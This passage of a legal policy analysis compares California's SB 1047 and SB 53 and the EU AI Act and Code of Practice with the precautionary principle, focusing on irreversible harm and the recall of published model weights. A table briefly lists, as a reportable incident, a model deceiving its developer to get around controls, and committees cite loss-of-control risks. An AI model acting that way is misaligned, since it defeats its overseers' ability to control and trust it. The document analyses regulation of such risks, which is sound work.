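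Better evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead to different rules. In the earlier examples, SB 53 could cover a repairable outage but probably not a permanent leak of genetic records. A drafter concerned mainly with permanence would have covered the leak rather than the outage.

Excluding lost share value and halving the casualty threshold both gave permanent harms relatively more weight, but that may not have been the purpose of either change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the first as a concession to opponents and didn't explain the second.

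### Size and delay in the case for SB 1047

The Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of SB 1047 for a hearing on 2 April 2024 drew attention to the "magnitude" of the dangers the bill addressed and called the required "level of potential carnage" substantial. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) defended the ban on dangerous releases on the grounds that it covered only "extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damages". People can often repair economic damage, so this argument is about the size of the harm. Neither committee used the word "irreversible" in its discussion of the bill.

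The outside sources they quoted also mostly concerned the size of harms. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that developers' confidence in a system should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". A federal risk management framework described AI risks as long-term or short-term, likely or unlikely, systemic or localised, and high or low in impact. "Long-term" is the closest of these to permanence, but a long-term harm can be repairable.

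Both committees also quoted a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned that a loss of control could lead to human extinction. Extinction is both the most permanent harm possible and the largest, so these references don't show whether permanence or scale mattered to the committees.

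A passage from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, comes closer to an argument about permanence. The think tank warned that if governments waited for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI, regulation would almost certainly come "too late", because AI develops faster than policy, nobody can easily predict what a new system will be able to do, and models spread quickly.

The first reason doesn't depend on permanence, since a legislature can also act too late to prevent fraud whose harm can be repaired. The third reason is more relevant to recall, because a model that has spread to thousands of computers is hard to withdraw. But the committees used the passage to support early regulation in general, not stricter rules on models that anyone can download.

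Wiener himself argued that developers should test the largest models before release because their capabilities were uncertain. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that models above the bill's compute threshold would be larger than any yet trained, and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities without testing them. This is half of the argument for waiting described earlier, that a developer can learn something useful first. In his statements to the two committees, he didn't mention the other half, that some releases can't be undone.

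The April version of the bill contained a rule that worked only if the developer could stop its model. A developer that wrongly but in good faith concluded that a model had no hazardous capabilities would still comply with the law if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. If it had already published the weights, however, it could shut down only its own copies. The Senate committee noticed a tension between this rule and another clause on unreasonable mistakes, but it didn't discuss published copies. In June, the Assembly committee removed the exemption for models that developers judged safe, partly because it required developers to assess a model before it existed.

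### Newsom's veto and the California Report

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 had little to do with permanence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes his veto message in its July analysis of SB 53. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether people would use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California couldn't wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

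His suggestion about settings would be difficult to apply to open-weight models. A company can restrict what customers do with a hosted model, but nobody can know in advance where people will use a downloaded one. Waiting for better evidence was also risky. The legislature passed another bill a year later, but no later bill could recall weights that a company had published in the meantime.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) warns that without proper safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harms. Governor Newsom's working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, wrote the report.

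The Assembly committee quoted another passage from the report, about energy companies that had privately documented "speculative yet potentially irreversible consequences" of their business. The working group argued that independent assessment of those predictions could have helped policymakers limit the long-term damage. The committee agreed and added that earlier audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis, and that accountability shouldn't depend on a catastrophe happening first.

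This is the clearest case of the committee using irreversible harm to justify a rule in its analyses. But the rule, which legislators later dropped, was a yearly independent audit of whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. The committee didn't use the argument to set the threshold for catastrophic risk or to propose holding back dangerous models.

SB 53's findings, the opening statements in which the legislature explains its purpose, also left out the working group's language about irreversible harm. The July version endorsed the working group's "sound principles" and warned of "catastrophic risks" from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It then made size an explicit reason for greater care by calling on developers to take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

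SB 53 defines "catastrophic" only by the size and cause of the harm. Legislators may have thought the word already covered permanent harm, as it often does in ordinary speech.

### What SB 53 lost between July and September

The July version of SB 53 placed more emphasis on whether a developer had kept control of its model than the September version did. The July column includes the committee's own amendments.

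| Event or duty | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property loss | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable, except in tests designed to elicit it | Also has to show materially increased catastrophic risk |
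| A model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable | Not on the list |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The change to the rule on weights matters most for recallability, because the July version would have required developers to report a theft even if no one had yet used the copy. In the earlier example, where a developer discovered a theft on day 3, the report would have been due on day 18. Under the enacted law, California might not hear about the theft until day 225.

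The July rule is evidence that SB 53's operative text once addressed the loss of a model, but not that legislators considered that loss permanent. The committee wanted to catch problems before they became catastrophes, and that aim applies equally to a theft the developer can still contain.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the later narrowing to opponents' concerns. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had complained that a developer couldn't feasibly report incidents involving systems it didn't control, including those others had built on open-source models. That objection is fair when it concerns what strangers do with a model, but it doesn't justify letting a developer stay silent about a theft from its own servers.

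The July version also distinguished violations that a company could correct from more serious ones. If a company broke the law unknowingly and created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, it would have 30 days to fix the problem, for example by publishing a missing report, and would owe no penalty if it did. For knowing violations that did create such a risk, the maximum penalty was $1 million for the first violation and $10 million for later ones. A violation that risked permanent harm had the same maximum as one that risked an equally catastrophic but repairable harm.

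### Recall as a reason for lighter duties

California's committees knew that open-weight models were different from closed ones. The Assembly committee's 2024 and 2025 analyses all repeat the explanation that anyone can examine an open-source tool, but can also alter it and use it to make deepfake pornography or propaganda. That explanation leaves out the fact that the publisher can't get the copies back.

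When the committees did discuss recall, they usually treated it as a reason to require less, as with SB 1047's shutdown duty and the shutdown disclosure proposed for SB 53. The July version of SB 53 also required a developer to describe how it would monitor and respond to incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer".

Each of these limits is reasonable by itself, because a law shouldn't require a company to do something impossible. But if a developer can do little after publishing a model, there is more reason to require care beforehand, an argument the committees didn't make.

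In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came close to addressing irreversibility. SB 1047 would have held the original developer responsible for copies of its model that someone had fine-tuned with nearly a third of the original computing power, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of those copies. It cited an unconfirmed leak suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times less text.

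To solve this, the committee let a state agency revise the fine-tuning threshold as evidence accumulated. Revisions would have helped with future models but wouldn't have made a published model easier to withdraw. SB 1047's safeguards and release ban did cover modified copies, so in practice publishers of open-weight models would have had to prove more before release. That result is consistent with a concern about recall, but the committee explained the coverage as a way to close a loophole. Under an earlier draft, a developer could have avoided most of its duties by copying its own model onto different hardware.

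### The European recitals and the Code

The AI Act's recitals use recallability to support earlier action, while in California it usually served the opposite purpose. Recital 112 cites concerns about recall as a reason for early notice of planned open-source releases, but this didn't lead to an earlier deadline for them.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists factors that affect systemic risk, including how a provider releases a model and whether people can remove its safeguards. It describes the worst outcomes by their extent, warning of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community, but it does not distinguish temporary harm from permanent harm. Recital 115 says providers should protect models against leaks and theft, which could serve either public safety or a company's property interests.

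The final Code of Practice goes further than the recitals by listing irreversibility in its operative text as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk. The Code takes its essential characteristics from the Act's definition, which doesn't mention irreversibility, so the lower ranking doesn't show that the drafters thought it unimportant. If they had made it essential, a large, fast-spreading but repairable harm would have met the Act's definition but not the Code's. The Code is supposed to help providers comply with the Act, so its drafters had little freedom to narrow the definition.

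## Whether the laws borrow the test of serious or irreversible damage

Environmental law already had a test for lawmakers who wanted to give more weight to permanent harm. It comes from the precautionary principle, which concerns what governments should do when scientists suspect a danger but can't yet confirm it.

### Principle 15 and stricter versions

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It has three parts:

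1. There is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.
2. Scientists are not fully certain about the threat.
3. Governments may not use that uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Principle 15 covers damage that is either serious or irreversible. An oil spill that ruins a coastline for ten years is serious even if the coast recovers, and the extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible even if few people notice. If Principle 15 had required damage to be both serious *and* irreversible, as the EU does for reports on critical infrastructure due within two days, it might have covered neither case.

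Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is weaker than its reputation suggests. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a government may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone protective measures. It can still postpone a measure because it costs too much or wouldn't work, and the principle doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

Other versions of the precautionary principle are stricter. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and prominent critic of the principle, quotes two of them in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Under the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed if people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

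### The principle in EU law

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2012) bases the EU's environmental policy on the precautionary principle but doesn't define it. The article lists preventive action as a separate principle. Lawyers usually speak of prevention when a danger is well established and of precaution when it is uncertain.

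The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the principle a wider scope that includes human, animal and plant health. Officials may rely on the principle once they have identified a possible harmful effect and a scientific evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. They shouldn't use the lack of a probability estimate to justify doing nothing, and they should consider the views of credible scientists, even those in the minority.

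The Commission also said that precautionary measures must be proportionate and consistent with similar measures, and that officials must weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They must review the measures as evidence improves and may not aim for zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but in other cases it is enough to fund research or warn the public. Companies bear the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale, but the Commission said this couldn't be a general rule.

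Irreversibility is much less prominent in the Communication than in the Rio Declaration. The Communication quotes Principle 15, but its own test is whether a possible danger is inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. Reversibility appears only in a list of things for scientists to evaluate, along with the extent, persistence and delay of the damage. The Code of Practice similarly lists irreversibility as one of six contributing characteristics of a systemic risk.

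The AI Act doesn't appear to mention the precautionary principle. EU lawmakers adopted the Act mainly under the Treaty's single-market powers, so Article 191 of the Treaty doesn't govern it directly. The principle appears by name in recital (g) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, where signatories recognise its important role, particularly for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. Recital (g) cites no provision of the Act, though several other recitals do, such as the one on proportionality, which cites Article 56(2).

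Recital (g) probably draws on the Commission's version of the principle. *The precautionary principle*, a summary of the Communication published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, similarly refers to cases where scientific data "do not permit a complete evaluation of the risk". The recital's reliance on that version might explain why it doesn't mention irreversibility, which the Commission had already made secondary.

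### How the AI laws compare with Principle 15

| Question from Principle 15 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is serious damage enough? | Yes, if it is a critical harm | Yes, if it fits the definition of catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk is systemic | Yes, if the risk is systemic |
| Is irreversible damage enough? | No | No | No | No, but it helps to show that a risk is systemic |
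| Does the text address scientific uncertainty? | Partly | Only in its findings | Not expressly | Yes, in recital (g) and the safety margins |
| Must a developer act before the evidence is complete? | If reasonable care requires it | If its own framework requires it | Not specified | Yes, unless it can justify accepting the risk |
| Do the measures have to be cost-effective? | Implied by "reasonable" | Not specified | Not specified | They must be proportionate to the risk |

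All of the instruments have some test of seriousness, but almost any law about disasters would. The other rows are better evidence of borrowing, and only the Code resembles Principle 15 in those rows.

Even in the Code, recital (g) has a modest practical effect. Its only stated consequence is that providers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. For example, if each of a company's last three models was much better at virology than the one before, the company should consider what the next one might be able to do. The recital doesn't specify what a provider should do if it still can't tell whether the danger is real.

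The Code's acceptance test comes closer to a precautionary rule, because its safety margin makes gaps in the evidence count somewhat against release. The provider also has to produce the evidence but, unlike a company that wants to sell a new pesticide, it doesn't need approval.

### Where foreseeability and precaution part company

SB 1047's main terms, "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care", come from negligence law, where the standard is what a careful person would have done. American judges sometimes apply that standard using a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Under that formula, a defendant was careless if a precaution they didn't take would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

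This formula is hard to use when nobody knows the probability. Suppose five biologists consider whether a new model could help someone alter a virus so that existing vaccines fail. Three doubt it, two think it is possible, and none will estimate the probability. The harm would cost $10 billion, and a safeguard that would prevent it costs $1 million. Under the formula, the developer should buy the safeguard if the probability is above one in 10,000. But if the probability could be anything from one in a million to one in a hundred, the expected harm is between $10,000 and $100 million, which could be less or more than the safeguard costs.

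Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant was careless, so this uncertainty helps the developer. Under Principle 15, a government couldn't use the uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it would still have to decide whether the safeguard was cost-effective. Economists usually call a measure cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, and officials can work that out without knowing how likely the harm is. But they must first choose the level, a decision the Commission called "eminently political".

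Under SB 53, the danger would have to be "foreseeable and material" to count as a catastrophic risk. The two biologists' warnings arguably make it foreseeable. The developer could argue that it isn't material, because nobody has shown that it is more than theoretical. If the developer is right, its safety framework doesn't have to cover the danger.

The findings at the start of SB 53 use more precautionary language, but they don't impose duties on developers. In them, California expresses concern that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". "Reasonable precaution" is an ordinary phrase, also used in negligence law, for what a careful person does.

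SB 1047 would have dealt with the biologists' warning better than its negligence language suggests. The California Legislature's enrolled text would have required a developer to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, a question about what is possible. The developer would also have had to assess, in its yearly statement, the risk that following its own safety protocol wouldn't be enough.

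A court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care could also consider the "quality and rigor" of its investigation. A company that ignored the two biologists might therefore have been careless even though nobody could estimate the risk. Negligence and precaution overlap here because the Commission regards research as one possible precautionary measure.

The bill and Principle 15 differ more over whether to release the model while the research continues. To block the release, the attorney general would have needed to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, even though three of the five experts disagreed. The court could also have compared the developer's protocol with those of its competitors. If the whole industry had ignored the same warning, this comparison would have helped the developer, although it was only one of several considerations under the bill. Principle 15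 involves no such comparison, which is an advantage when an industry is new and its usual practices may be poor.

The Code would require a provider to assess this danger whatever the biologists thought, because biological attacks are one of its four specified risks. Recital (g) matters more for dangers that aren't specified. Suppose psychologists suspect that children who talk to chatbots for hours every day may permanently lose some ability to read other people's feelings, but there are no long-term studies. The provider might argue that an unknown probability is no reason to list the risk, citing recital (i), under which doubts about Appendix 1 are resolved partly by the probability and severity of harm. The AI Office could cite recital (g) in reply, and would have the better argument, because under recital (i) signatories should also interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of assessing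 and reducing systemic risks.

The AI Act slightly weakens the AI Office's position. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, so California's SB 53 isn't the only law to use foreseeability. But "foreseeable" can mean only that a sensible person would think of the danger, and SB 53 also requires the risk to be material.

The choice between the two approaches matters much less when a danger is well understood. If testers have confirmed that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, negligence law already gives the developer a strong reason to act, and the precautionary principle adds little.

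### Sunstein's criticism and his narrower principles

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He thinks this form leads "in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software. Criminals might use it to attack hospitals, so the strong principle forbids release. But hospitals could use the same model to repair the flaws, and patients might die if hospitals don't get it in time, so the principle also forbids delay. Giving the model only to selected hospitals leaves the others exposed, and the model could still leak.

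Sunstein thinks people find the strong principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and often neglect how likely a bad outcome is. A legislator who has just read about AI agents breaking into another company may focus on the dangers of release and give little thought to a medical discovery that a delay would postpone.

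This criticism applies much less to the laws compared here. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) cited Principle 15 as a weak version of the precautionary principle that he considered quite sensible, and recital (g) is no stronger. None of the laws makes a developer prove that its model is harmless. The early SB 1047 exemption for models without hazardous capabilities came closest, but developers that didn't qualify could still have gone ahead with safeguards.

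The Center for Progressive Reform objects in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that the risks on each side of a choice are often unequal. For example, saving energy would make many offshore oil wells unnecessary, and the group sees a danger of catastrophic, irreversible harm from drilling but no appreciable risk from saving energy.

This is a good answer to the claim that precaution never gives guidance, but the example is unusually one-sided. Withholding a frontier model nearly always leaves somebody worse off. A regulator who compares the risks on both sides is already doing much of what Sunstein recommends, which is to consider all the consequences of a decision. The Commission's version also requires this comparison.

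Sunstein accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster can be sensible, much like buying insurance. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed two narrower principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) described this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while gathering information. This principle turns the value of waiting, discussed earlier, into a rule for regulators. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible.

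| Example | Irreversible harm principle | Catastrophic harm principle |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a million people's genetic records | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| A $100 billion outage that engineers can repair | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| An engineered pandemic | Applies | Applies |

SB 1047's release ban resembles the catastrophic harm principle, since it singled out very large harms and required special care to avoid them. SB 53 covers similar harms but mainly requires disclosure. Neither law resembles the irreversible harm principle. The closest match is the Code's suggestion that a provider might initially keep a model's weights private. People would lose the benefits of downloading the model during that time, and this loss would be the premium for avoiding irreversible harm. But the safeguard is optional, so a provider can skip it.

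Deciding how much to give up for precaution is hard when nobody knows the probability of harm. Applying Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm still requires some judgement about marginal risk.

### Which model the laws follow

Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act is precautionary. Teichmann (2025) thinks, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, that the Act's system of risk levels is meant to reconcile the precautionary principle with proportionality, so that low-risk AI doesn't face undue burdens. He describes the principle as preventing "serious or irreparable harm under uncertainty", which is close to the Rio wording. The Act's wording supports the proportionality part of his reading more directly than the precautionary part.

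*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, calls the Act product safety legislation "at heart" because it treats AI systems as products that companies must make safe by following common European rules. The Act's vocabulary of providers, markets, withdrawal and recall fits this description. But product safety law can itself be precautionary. According to the EUR-Lex summary, officials may use the precautionary principle to stop the distribution of products likely to be hazardous, or to order their withdrawal. The European Commission has a similar power to request withdrawals of general-purpose models.

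The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also regards current AI rules as precautionary, but sees this as a fault (AEI, 2024). It says the rules rely on risk-management frameworks that grew out of the precautionary principle and that suited older AI systems but work badly for large language models. It would prefer to regulate specific applications.

That might work well for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, where officials can study one use at a time. For a downloadable model, it has the same problem as Newsom's suggestion about high-risk settings, because nobody knows the uses in advance. If the usual methods of assessing risk don't suit these models, their dangers are more uncertain, which gives a government more reason to consider precaution.

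A legislature can act on the precautionary principle without requiring companies to follow it, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. California passed SB 53 before any AI catastrophe had happened and while experts still disagreed about how likely one was. The Commission counts informing the public about a product's possible dangers as a precautionary measure, so by its standard SB 53 could qualify as a mild one. But the law's duties for developers depend on foreseeable, material risks and on promises the companies write themselves.

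The Code borrows the precautionary principle's treatment of uncertainty but not the Rio Declaration's test of serious or irreversible damage. The AI Act mostly follows product safety law. SB 1047 followed negligence law and added a ban on release, while SB 53 combines disclosure with a test of foreseeability.

Legislators had at least one good reason not to copy the Rio test word for word. Damage can meet the test just by being irreversible, so a version that applied to people instead of the environment would cover ladders, because a fall from one can injure someone permanently. A usable version would need a minimum size for irreversible harm too, though it could be much lower than the minimum for repairable harm.
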